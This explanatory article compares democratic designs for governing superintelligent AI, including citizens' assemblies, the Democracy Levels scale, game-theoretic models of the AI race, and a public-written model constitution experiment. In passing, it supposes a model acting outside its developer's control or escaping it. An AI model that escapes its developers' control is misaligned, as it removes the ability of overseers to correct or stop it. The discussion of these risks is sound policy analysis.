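# Democratic proposals for governing superintelligent AI, compared with other governance designs

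## What has to be decided about superintelligent AI, and what makes a decision democratic

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The companies trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, develop frontier AI, which means the most capable models that exist or are in development at a given time. Leaders of major AI companies expect superintelligence within years, as Rost notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026).

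For now, people inside these companies decide most of what gets built and how it behaves, within whatever limits the law sets. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a few decision-makers typically make the consequential design choices. The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki warns in its *Framework for democratic AI governance* (2026) that if democratic safeguards begin only when a system reaches the public, its design, data and development are left to private companies.

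Proposals for changing this arrangement differ over who should decide instead. The candidates include citizens picked by lottery, elected legislatures, international bodies, a population that owns the technology in common, panels of experts, and the AI itself. Many of the proposals are called "democratic", but the word means quite different things in different proposals.

### The decisions at stake

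Five decisions recur in the debate:

1. Whether anyone should build superintelligence, and how fast. The pace matters most if AI systems help to build their own more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, because any public process would then have less time to do its work.
2. What values the models follow. AI companies train models on written principles of behaviour, or model rules. OpenAI calls its document a Model Spec and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.
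3. Who may use the models, and who receives the wealth they generate.
4. What to do in an emergency, for instance when a model acts outside its developer's control and someone must choose within hours whether to shut it down.
5. Who reviews the people in charge, and who can overrule or replace them.

Each of these breaks up into smaller choices. Bachmann and colleagues see room for collective input at every stage of a system's development, from whether to build it to its training data, the labels on that data, its architecture and the objectives it learns to pursue. They concede that architecture is usually too technical for the public to decide directly, but people may still hold views about what it affects, such as how far anyone can explain the system's behaviour, or its environmental impact. Someone must also decide how much weight each group's preferences carry at each stage. Bachmann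 and colleagues want this decided democratically too, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers, because a company could otherwise set public input aside on technical grounds.

Hardly anyone wants the public to decide everything. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that the moral case for making a decision democratically is stronger when it harms or benefits outsiders, when they cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release, whether AI agents can be legal persons, and major changes to a model that many people depend on. The decision to build superintelligence seems to meet these conditions about as fully as any decision could, because even people who never use a chatbot would live with the results.

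### Four meanings of "democratic AI"

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that AI companies use "democratisation" for four different aims: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits, and its governance. Microsoft used the term to mean putting AI into every application. Stability AI, which let anyone download its image generator, took the motto "AI by the people, for the people". Among academic papers that use the term, 75% do not state the goal of democratization and 59% do not explain how it comes about, according to *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024). When researchers do state a goal, it is mainly wider access and use.

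A slightly different division works better for comparing ways of governing superintelligence. Use and development can be combined as wide access, meaning that many people can run the technology, study it or build on it. Profits belong under wide ownership or benefit. One example is the Windfall Clause, under which a company commits in advance to donate a meaningful share of its profits once they exceed, for example, 1% of the world's economic output. Governance needs to be split in two. Seger and colleagues use it to cover existing democratic institutions, such as legislatures, and a possible regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, as well as processes in which ordinary citizens take part directly. These should be separated because rule by elected governments and participation by citizens give power to different people, and their supporters often disagree.

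The four meanings can also conflict. For example, the main direct users of an AI drug-discovery tool would be a small group of pharmaceutical researchers, but other people could use it to find toxins for chemical weapons. If the public, fairly consulted, wanted access restricted, democratic governance would conflict with wide access. Seger and colleagues argue that governance should take precedence, because spreading a technology is only as desirable as the people it affects judge it to be. They think people who only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility".

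That argument is convincing against anyone who treats access as democracy, but it does less to reassure people who fear the majority. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, uses "democratizing" to mean that many people have access to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is the sense Seger and colleagues would abandon. Dickens contrasts this with two arrangements built around a singleton, a single AI with no rival. In one, a democratic government controls the AI, and in the other, people vote on what it should do. Dickens objects that majority control can force everyone to live as the majority wants, and that after superintelligence people would keep their civil liberties only if its controllers allowed it.

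Ovadya and colleagues accept much of this. They write that most choices about AI should ideally rest with the individual user, and that collective decisions are for choices that affect other people or the whole society. Dickens would like people to have a vote on whether companies may build unsafe, self-improving superintelligence. These positions are compatible, because personal access might help people protect their interests once the technology exists, but it doesn't let them refuse its creation.

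### Legitimacy, deliberation and sortition

Ovadya and colleagues borrow their definition of a democratic process from political philosophy. It requires that participants have "a kind of equality" at an essential stage of the process. Elections and well-run citizens' assemblies meet this test. A forum in which companies, universities and charities negotiate may be useful, but it does not meet the test because the public has no equal standing in it.

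People usually want equality for the sake of legitimacy. A decision-maker is legitimate when people have reason to accept its decisions even if they dislike them. Seger and colleagues stress that a democratic process succeeds if people accept that it was fair and well considered, even if not everyone is persuaded that it reached the best answer. Philosophers disagree about where legitimacy comes from. In Rost's survey of the theories, John Rawls requires that power rest on reasons accessible to all citizens, while Jürgen Habermas requires that laws grow out of discussion among free and equal people. David Estlund warns against the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing better than others is enough to give someone the right to rule them. Joseph Raz is more permissive. He holds that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason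 to do. People may judge this by the authority's record without understanding its reasoning, but they must be able to assess that record, which is hard if the authority is far more intelligent than they are.

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh evidence and give one another reasons before they judge. Under an older theory of democracy, it was optional because properly counting the votes in free and fair elections was enough to make a result legitimate. Deliberative democrats hold instead that laws get their authority from a public exchange of arguments among free and equal citizens, as Landemore explains in *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy* (2017). The difference matters in practice because a survey records what people think when asked, and many will have thought very little about a subject as unfamiliar as superintelligence.

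A whole country cannot easily hold one discussion, so someone has to select who takes part. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population. A citizens' assembly is a body selected this way that hears evidence, deliberates, and makes recommendations or decisions. The lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, at least in principle, and prevents volunteers who already hold strong views from dominating the assembly. Several groups want such assemblies to set limits on AI.

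In practice, a lottery only decides who gets an invitation. In a 2022 symposium on Landemore's later work, the political scientist Christopher Achen pointed out that 80% of the people drawn for an assembly in Iceland refused to take part. In Canada and the Netherlands, well over 90% refused. Well-educated people held more than double their proportionate share of seats in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands. Organisers can correct for education with quotas, but willingness is much harder to correct for, because people who agree to give up several weekends may differ from people of the same age and schooling who do not. The only remedies Achen saw were compelling people to attend or spending heavily on recruiting the reluctant.

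Whatever the method of selection, the result can be binding or advisory. The authority must carry out a binding result and may ignore an advisory one.

### Open democracy

Among AI developers "open" usually describes a model that anyone can download. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, gives the word another meaning in her book *Open Democracy* (2020), where what should be open to ordinary citizens is power itself. USAPP (2022), a blog of the London School of Economics, lists her five principles in a review of a volume to which she contributed:

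- participation rights, which let citizens start legislation or call a popular vote as well as cast one;
- deliberation;
- the majoritarian principle, by which a majority decides when discussion ends without consensus;
- democratic representation, which may work by lottery or by people putting themselves forward, and need not involve elections;
- transparency.

Her 2017 essay has a somewhat different list, in which rotation in office is a separate principle and "openness" covers both direct participation and transparency. There she ranks two values, inclusiveness and equality, above all the institutional principles. Inclusiveness gives every adult member a share of power, and equality makes the shares equal.

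Landemore reached this position by testing elected government against five criteria from the political scientist Robert Dahl: effective participation, an equal vote at the decisive stage, informed understanding, control of the agenda, and the inclusion of all adults. Modern elections with universal suffrage satisfy equal voting and inclusion. She argues that they fail the other three because voters choose their rulers every few years and otherwise criticise from outside. Control of the agenda bears most directly on AI. If people may comment on how a model behaves but may not ask whether the company should build the next one, the public has little control over its own future.

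Landemore proposes replacing the elected legislature with the open mini-public, a large assembly chosen by lot that can take up any subject. Citizens can put matters before it by petition, contribute through a permanent online platform, and vote in referendums on central issues. She would tolerate an elected executive if it stayed subordinate to the legislature, and she expects real reforms to mix lotteries with elections for a long time.

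Peter Stone, another contributor to the Mansbridge symposium, doubted that this amounts to popular rule. He argued that under Landemore's scheme each citizen has an equal chance of power, but the people as a whole barely act. Landemore replied that participation rights leave room for mass movements and referendums, and that the system needs moments of mass authorisation to be legitimate. She granted that she spends comparatively little time on them in her book. The disagreement would matter a good deal in deciding whether to build superintelligence. A few hundred people chosen by lot could study the question for months, but everyone else would have to live with an answer they had no part in giving. A referendum would let every adult vote, though most would have studied the question far less.

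### The Democracy Levels

Decisions can also be more or less democratic. Ovadya and colleagues built a scale, modelled on the autonomy levels for self-driving cars, on which control passes in steps from a "unilateral authority" to a democratic process. A unilateral authority is a body, such as an AI company or a regulator, that can act without meaningful checks. Their sample decision is a set of rules on how far an AI system may go in persuading people.

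| Level | Who holds which power | How the rules on persuasion come about |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The authority decides alone. | The company writes the rules. |
| L1 | A democratic process informs the authority, which chooses when to hold it and what to ask. | Citizens make recommendations. The company interprets them and writes the rules. |
| L2 | The process produces a complete decision that takes effect by default. The authority can amend or veto it only by a procedure or criteria set beforehand. | Citizens write the rules. The company applies them as they stand unless it uses its power to amend or veto. |
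| L3 | The decision binds the authority, provided it is feasible and within the agreed remit. | The company must apply the citizens' rules unless a pre-established process finds them infeasible. |
| L4 | The authority commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a given condition arises. | A company's plan to deploy a new model, for example, automatically starts a binding process on the rules. |
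| L5 | A system of democratic bodies that check one another governs the whole domain, including when and how to hold each process. | These bodies decide when to revise the rules and what triggers a revision. |

Each step removes one of the company's means of control. At L1 the company still does the drafting, and at L2 it gives that up but keeps a veto. At L3 it loses the veto but can still avoid an unwelcome verdict by never asking the question, which L4 prevents. At L5 the power to change the procedure also moves away from the company, so this level covers the fifth decision on the earlier list, who reviews those in charge.

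Most existing cases are at the lower levels. Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment with publicly sourced model rules and Meta's public forums on AI arguably at L1. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, reaches L4 for those rulings but only L1 for its wider policy advice. The board also shows why the level alone is a poor measure of democracy, since Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore separately assess how good the process is, whether the authority can legally and technically bind itself, and whether the public trusts the arrangement. Moving to a higher level with a poorly informed or easily manipulated process can bind everyone to a bad decision. A company may also be at different levels for different matters, such as L2 for releasing models and L4 for model rules. A binding commitment can run for a fixed period,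 such as two years.

The scale suits companies better than parliaments, because no level quite describes a law that binds a company that has not agreed to hand over any power. Ovadya and colleagues say their levels can also apply to regulators. They regard government action as crucial but insufficient alone, because companies know more about their own systems, can act faster than governments, and operate across borders.

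### Han's grid

In *From Chatbots to Policy Makers*, the philosopher Sung Jun Han (2025) offers a simpler scheme that uses two of the same distinctions. It sorts systems into four categories by whether their inputs come from citizens and whether their outputs are binding. ChatGPT takes input from citizens, but its output isn't binding. A voting system that worked out from everyone's answers what citizens would want if fully informed, and then enacted it, would meet both conditions. Multivac, the computer in an Isaac Asimov story that settles an election by questioning one representative voter, has binding output but not democratic inputs. A fitness tracker meets neither condition.

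Han's grid sorts AI systems that help to make decisions. Rost reads it as a map of AI governance, and places a superintelligence with authority over people in the box for binding power without democratic process. One can also adapt the grid to sort the ways people govern AI. A statute or an L3 assembly is democratic and binding, while an L1 consultation is democratic but advisory. A company's own decision to release a model is binding but undemocratic, and an expert panel's report is neither binding nor democratic. L2 falls between binding and advisory, because its results bind only until the company uses its veto.

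The two uses of the grid should be kept separate because a binding verdict affects citizens' power differently in each. Citizens gain power when an assembly's verdict on AI binds a company, but they may lose it when an AI system's verdict binds them, even though they supplied the inputs. Han plans to defend only certain limited models in which AI verdicts bind citizens as compatible with self-government.

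## Citizens chosen by lot should set the limits

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus both told the US Congress that AI needed a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota of the philanthropic initiative Schmidt Futures, and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, replied that neither witness had mentioned the public. They wanted a global citizens' assembly to agree on the boundaries of AI and draw up a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would then write policies to suit their own laws and politics. The United Nations would commission the process, but specialists in AI and in public participation would design and run it with former assembly members.

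Landemore and Tang still favour assemblies, but they have changed their plans as the time available seems to have shrunk. In August 2026 Landemore proposed starting with a mass consultation on chatbots. In September she and Tang argued that an assembly could help rival companies and countries slow down together.

### Why ordinary people should decide

Much of the case for having citizens set the limits is that the decision depends on values as well as technical knowledge. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to escape its developer's control, but how much of that risk to accept in exchange for faster medical research is a judgement about what matters, and engineers have no special claim to make it for everyone else. In July 2026, over 200 researchers in economics and AI, including 17 Nobel laureates, published a statement calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders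 to steer AI. Landemore objected in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that the signatories mentioned society only as a beneficiary. She argues that "more people, not fewer, need a say before consequential decisions are made."

Supporters also distrust the bodies that decide now. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas attribute the board's defeat partly to a lack of legitimacy, because its four remaining directors answered to nobody and barely explained themselves. They expect state regulators to be too slow to hold AI companies to account, and want citizens' assemblies to do it. But the board probably also gave way because nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and an assembly without legal authority could face the same pressure.

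Claudia Chwalisz, who runs the organisation DemocracyNext, argues in Denizen's podcast episode *Citizens Assemblies* that politicians are open to lobbying because they need campaign money and think about the next election. Members of an assembly cannot stand again, so they have no campaign to fund. This matters a good deal for AI, where the companies under discussion are among the richest in the world. Lobbyists could still try to influence the members or the experts who brief them, but they would have only a few months to do so and would not know beforehand who those people would be.

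### How organisers build an assembly

Organisers first invite a large random sample of people. For a 2024 assembly on fraudulent online advertising, Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random numbers and ended up with 447 members, according to Tang. Because many people refuse, organisers then hold a second, stratified lottery among the volunteers.

Suppose a country wants an assembly of 100 and invites 10,000 adults, of whom 500 volunteer. Organisers want the right balance of age and of town and country:

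| Group | Invited | Volunteers | Seats from a plain lottery | Seats from a stratified lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, under 40 | 2,800 | 70 | 14 | 28 |
| City, 40 and over | 3,200 | 250 | 50 | 32 |
| Country, under 40 | 1,200 | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Country, 40 and over | 2,800 | 160 | 32 | 28 |

In a plain lottery, every volunteer has a one-in-five chance of a seat, and older city people take half the seats on average. In the stratified lottery, organisers give each group seats in proportion to its population and draw names within the group. The drawback is that volunteers no longer have equal odds. A young volunteer from the country has a 60% chance of a seat, while an older one from the city has about a 13% chance.

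Real assemblies balance more traits than this. Two sexes, five age bands, eight regions and three levels of education make 240 combinations, which is more than the assembly has seats. Organisers therefore usually set a separate quota for each trait and use software to find a panel that meets them all.

No quota makes the 20 young rural volunteers typical of the 1,180 who did not volunteer, which is the problem of willingness that Achen raised. Organisers can reduce this problem by adding a quota for attitudes to AI, but they need a reliable figure on which to base it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls, each with a differently worded question, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An American assembly of 100 should therefore have between 55 and 77 members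 who hold that view, depending on which poll the organisers use.

The members hear evidence from specialists and people with a stake in the matter, and can question them. They then discuss the evidence in small groups, where a facilitator keeps them on the subject and stops confident speakers from taking over. The groups draft recommendations, the whole assembly amends them, and the members vote. Whoever picks the specialists and words the question has considerable influence over the result, so the 2023 plan separated the body that commissions an assembly from the people who run it.

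In Taiwan the members sat in groups of ten, and anyone with an idea had to persuade the other nine before it went further. Software facilitated the discussions by showing each group its transcript, how far its members agreed, and how their ideas might fit together. Tang, in a conversation transcribed on SayIt, compares it to "a glorified chess clock". A report on discussions in 45 rooms usually takes days to write, but the organisers had theirs the same day. The assembly's subject, fraudulent advertising, is easier than superintelligence because everyone has seen the harm it does and hardly anyone defends it. The Taiwanese case is therefore better evidence about speed than about whether an assembly could settle a deep disagreement over AI.

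### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore's plan starts with the fastest method available and adds slower ones for as long as time allows, because she is not sure that the world has several years. If it does, she would hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly.

The first tier is a consultation through AI platforms, whose chatbots would ask people what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. OpenAI and Meta each report about a billion monthly users for their chatbots, and Google reports more than 900 million. AI models would combine the answers into a draft, a step that raises its own questions of fairness. Landemore expects an interim text within months. It would show regional differences, for example if Western users cared most about personal privacy while Africans and Indians prioritized development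 and control over their own data.

This tier offers speed and reach. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But people who don't use chatbots would be left out, and Landemore concedes that the text would have limited legitimacy. She also worries that if one company's model turned millions of answers into one draft, outsiders would have only that company's account of how it did so.

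In the second tier, people would deliberate online in real time with AI facilitators. They would test the draft, replace parts of it, and give reasons that others can examine. Landemore sets no date for this tier but thinks it could still be quick enough. Her precedent is Meta's 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality, which brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups. Even a deliberation that large includes only a very small part of humanity, so the second tier would improve the reasoning far more than the coverage.

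The third tier consists of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. This tier would add representative selection and official standing, but it would take years. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* recounts that France's climate convention alone took its 150 members seven long weekends. Language is a smaller obstacle than money and authority, since EU institutions have already run ten panels with around 2,000 randomly selected citizens from across the union. Landemore looks to governments for funding and a commitment to act on the results, and to the UN to convene the final assembly.

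This sequence would give the world some kind of text even if time ran out early. The risk is that the first draft would set the terms for everything after it, and it would come from platforms whose owners it is supposed to restrain. Landemore appeals by name to Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta because she thinks they may be better placed than any government to start the process. She wants the UN to guarantee that the companies do not end up owning it. That guarantee would be stronger if someone independent also wrote the questions for the first tier.

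### Why the result would not be law

An assembly cannot make law for states that have not agreed to obey it. Landemore therefore expects a global AI constitution to bind states only in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and those who flouted it would damage their reputations. She also thinks countries outside the arrangement could lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips and computing power.

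She acknowledges that many signatories of the Declaration violate it daily, but she prefers a weak norm to none. Timing is a bigger problem. The UN adopted the Declaration in 1948, and the treaties that turned most of it into law took effect only in 1976. Her plan is urgent because superintelligence may be a few years away, but the kind of authority she has in mind takes decades to build. The material penalties would work faster, but mainly against countries that buy their chips abroad. The United States would lose much less from being excluded, because its companies design most of the advanced chips.

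On the Democracy Levels scale this is L1, since governments and companies would decide what to do about the result.

### The race as a stag hunt

A weak norm might be enough if the companies and governments in the race would all rather slow down. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower improvement of AI models and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Altman made the same pledge within hours, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) explain that the race continued anyway because companies compete with each other inside a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use fear of China as their main argument against binding rules, so ending the international race would remove the best excuse for the domestic one.

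They compare both races to the stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others. For AI, the stag is development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

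Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pace (keep to a safe speed) or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Racing yields 3 whatever the rival does. Pacing yields 4 if the rival also paces and nothing otherwise. If a company thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing yields 4*p* on average, which matches racing only when *p* is at least 3/4. A company that gives its rival a 50% chance of pacing will therefore race, even though both would be better off if both paced. The requirement becomes stricter with more rivals. If a single defector is enough to reduce the yield from pacing to nothing, a company facing four independent rivals needs each of them to be about 93% likely to pace.

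In this game, pacing is in everyone's interest once each player's confidence rises above the threshold, so no player has to punish another. Landemore and Tang call raising this confidence assurance, and say that it needs verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide some verification. But the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so they are unlikely to reassure a rival company, and even less likely to reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang look instead to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

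The argument depends on the reward for racing alone. Suppose that a company which races while its rival paces gets 5 instead of 3, because it captures the market or gains a decisive military advantage for its country:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Racing is now worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from pacing for every possible probability. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B does the same, and both end up with 3 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and assurance does not solve it, because A still gains by racing when it has proof that B has slowed down.

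Verification can still help if the game repeats. Suppose B discovers A's cheating after one round and races from then on. A gets 5 once and 3 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. Pacing is better for A as long as A values each round at least half as much as the one before. Rivals in an ordinary market might well meet that condition. The condition fails if a single round of racing produces a superintelligence that settles the contest, because B would have no later round in which to retaliate.

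The statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk are weak evidence that the real race is a stag hunt, although they fit one. Every player in a prisoner's dilemma also wants the others to slow down, and a company that intended to race would gain from persuading its rivals to do so. The pledges to admit evaluators are better evidence because companies must give something up to keep them.

The evidence on governments points the other way. Two days after Amodei's call, President Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Hendrix quotes in reporting that the administration rejected a slowdown. The payoff for racing alone is well above 4 for anyone who believes this, and far lower for anyone who thinks a rushed superintelligence could destroy its makers. The two sides may therefore be playing different games. If even one side has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the other has to expect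 it to race, and the cooperation possible in a stag hunt fails.

Tang seems to recognise that assurance has limits. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), published eight days before the joint essay, Tang warns that under voluntary pledges "whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead." Tang cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Firms changed their refrigerants once the treaty had set a date, and Tang concludes that the AI race needs shared rules as well as good intentions.

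Rules work by changing the payoffs. In the second table, any penalty of more than one point for racing alone turns the game back into a stag hunt. An assembly could not impose a fine, but a government that defied its verdict might lose votes, and a company that did so might lose customers and staff. That is plausible in the United States, given polling on the pace of AI, but much less so in China, whose leaders do not face competitive elections.

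As a witness, the assembly would depend on technical evaluators, because its members could not inspect a training run themselves. But they could choose the evaluators and set the thresholds in advance, which would address the main complaint about the present pledges. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* similarly has assemblies set limits on what officials may do in an emergency. Trust between the two powers is harder to establish. Americans might doubt that Chinese members could speak freely, and Beijing might doubt the independence of an assembly that began on American platforms.

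### The Citizens' Track and five templates

A global assembly needs some connection to the meetings where governments negotiate. The Citizens' Track on AI Governance is a campaign to build that connection. Its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, an organisation that wants communities to have more say over data and AI. The campaign's white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026), asks international bodies to create "docking points", places in the official process where negotiators must make room for evidence from public deliberations. It asks funders to pay for community assemblies and the institutions that would link them to global forums, and it asks practitioners to share good evidence and materials.

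The campaign launched the paper and a book of cases of public participation in July 2026, at a side event of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*). The organisers then held a workshop at the Palais des Nations in Geneva to plan a track tied to the UN Dialogue and to the AI summit that Geneva will host in 2027 (Davies 2026, *Citizens' Track on AI Governance*). In September the campaign was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies, with workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington, according to the Citizens' Track on AI website.

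This plan is more modest than Landemore's and probably easier to carry out, because it uses meetings that governments already attend and doesn't need the heads of AI companies to lend their platforms. But a docking point guarantees only a hearing. Davies and colleagues hope that outside pressure will make up for this, through community audits and what they call "hard civic power".

In an earlier report on the options for global deliberation, Connected by Data set out five templates:

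- **A deliberative review of AI summits and scientific reports.** Citizens examine what governments and experts have produced and respond to it. The connection to official business is close, but officials keep control of the agenda.
- **An independent global assembly on AI.** This resembles the last stage of Landemore's plan. Members can choose their own questions, and no government is obliged to answer them.
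- **Distributed dialogues around the world.** Local groups hold their own discussions, and organisers bring the results together. Many more people can take part, though their conclusions may be hard to compare.
- **A collective intelligence process supported by technology.** Software gathers and sorts the views of large numbers of people, much as in Landemore's first tier.
- **AI as a topic in other deliberations.** Organisers add questions about AI to assemblies that are going ahead anyway, which is cheap and quick but leaves less time for the subject.

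*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a standing global assembly that could host the last template. The assembly was then being set up, with climate as its first subject. Patel and Wilson believe that such an institution could educate millions of people about AI and offset the national rivalry that drives the AI race.

None of the five would suit every decision about superintelligence. A review tied to a yearly summit could comment on safety thresholds as they develop. Whether to build superintelligence at all should go to an independent assembly, because governments and companies that have already decided to race are unlikely to put that question on an agenda they control.

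### Can a few hundred people speak for billions?

A random sample of a few hundred people can represent billions quite well, because its accuracy depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. In a random assembly of 400, the share of members who hold a given view will usually be within five percentage points of the share in the whole population, whether that is Norway's or the world's. If 55% of humanity favoured a pause, the chance that fewer than half of the members did would be about 2%.

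By the same arithmetic, small groups would often have no members. In a world assembly of 400, each seat would represent about 20 million people. India would have around 70 members and the United States about 17, while Norway would have none in roughly three draws out of four. Local and national assemblies, like those in the third tier, would partly make up for this. Organisers could also reserve seats for small countries, but then some people would have a better chance of a seat than others.

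Sampling theory covers only the views that members bring with them. Deliberation is supposed to change those views, and afterwards the members may no longer agree with the people they resemble. Supporters reply that the assembly shows what the public would think if everyone had time to study the matter. Organisers could test that claim by running several assemblies in parallel on the same question, with different members, experts and facilitators. If the assemblies reached similar conclusions, it would be hard to attribute the result to who happened to be in the room. This would multiply the expense, and DemNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* (2026) describes even single assemblies as slow, costly and hard to scale, although over 1,000 have now been run.

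A deeper objection is that an assembly can resemble the public without representing it. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* traces the case for assemblies to what the political theorist Hanna Pitkin called descriptive representation, the old idea that a good legislature is an exact image of the country. Resemblance does not make members accountable, because nobody voted for them and nobody can vote them out if they are careless or mistaken. The absence of re-election, which in Chwalisz's argument protects members from donors, also protects them from the public.

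The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* adds that a mini-public meets for a limited period, while democracy depends on lasting publics that shape how people act together. An AI company could wait for a mini-public to disband, but a movement, party or trade union would still exist the following year.

These objections are strong against an assembly that decides alone, but weaker if its proposal goes to a referendum or a parliament, where people outside the assembly can reject it. Landemore's third tier includes referendums where they are possible. For a permanent choice such as building superintelligence, the requirement for outside approval should be firmer than she makes it.

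She also replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them without throwing them away. The comparison supports starting with an imperfect process, provided people can correct it later. But women in many countries waited more than a century for the vote, while people left out of a decision to build superintelligence might have only a few years to object, and perhaps no way to reverse it.

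## AI companies should ask the public how their models should behave

An AI company can act on public input itself, whereas a citizens' assembly has to persuade someone else to carry out its recommendations. The company writes its own model rules and can change them without a treaty or a vote in parliament. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour no more than about three months ahead (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI, 2026), so it has regular chances to revise the text. A new rule can then reach everyone who uses the model, which is about a billion people a month for ChatGPT.

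Supporters add that a company cannot avoid choosing between values. A model asked for a one-sided political speech must either write it or refuse, and greater intelligence will not settle which is right. OpenAI gives this as a reason for writing down rules that outsiders can debate. Users can adjust some of a model's behaviour, but many will keep the defaults, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that "no single person or institution" should define ideal behaviour for everyone.

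### From a statement to a trained model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to steer technology, had about 1,000 Americans write a constitution for a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public.

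The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. They turned away anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Each had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements as examples of useful ones, seven of them based on ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

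One statement was "AI should be respectful". A statement needed support in both of the opinion groups that Polis's software found among the voters to enter the constitution. The researchers took the best-supported statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged statements that made the same point so that no idea counted twice. They then turned each idea into an instruction for comparing answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

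The instruction takes that form because of Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. These choices train a scoring system, which then rewards the model for answers the judge would prefer. The public's principles therefore affect the model only through the AI judge's interpretation of them.

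The researchers also influenced the result, as they acknowledge. For example, they removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no way of doing so. AI agents can now send messages and fill in forms, so it would be a serious proposal today. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, although people who agree on honesty and kindness may disagree about which matters more when a truthful answer would hurt.

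### What the public's rules changed

Roughly half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and number of training steps.

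| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as judged by human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as judged by human raters | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the models equivalent, which is fair for knowledge, mathematics and helpfulness. On harmlessness, the public's model was slightly worse, by a margin that was barely statistically significant.

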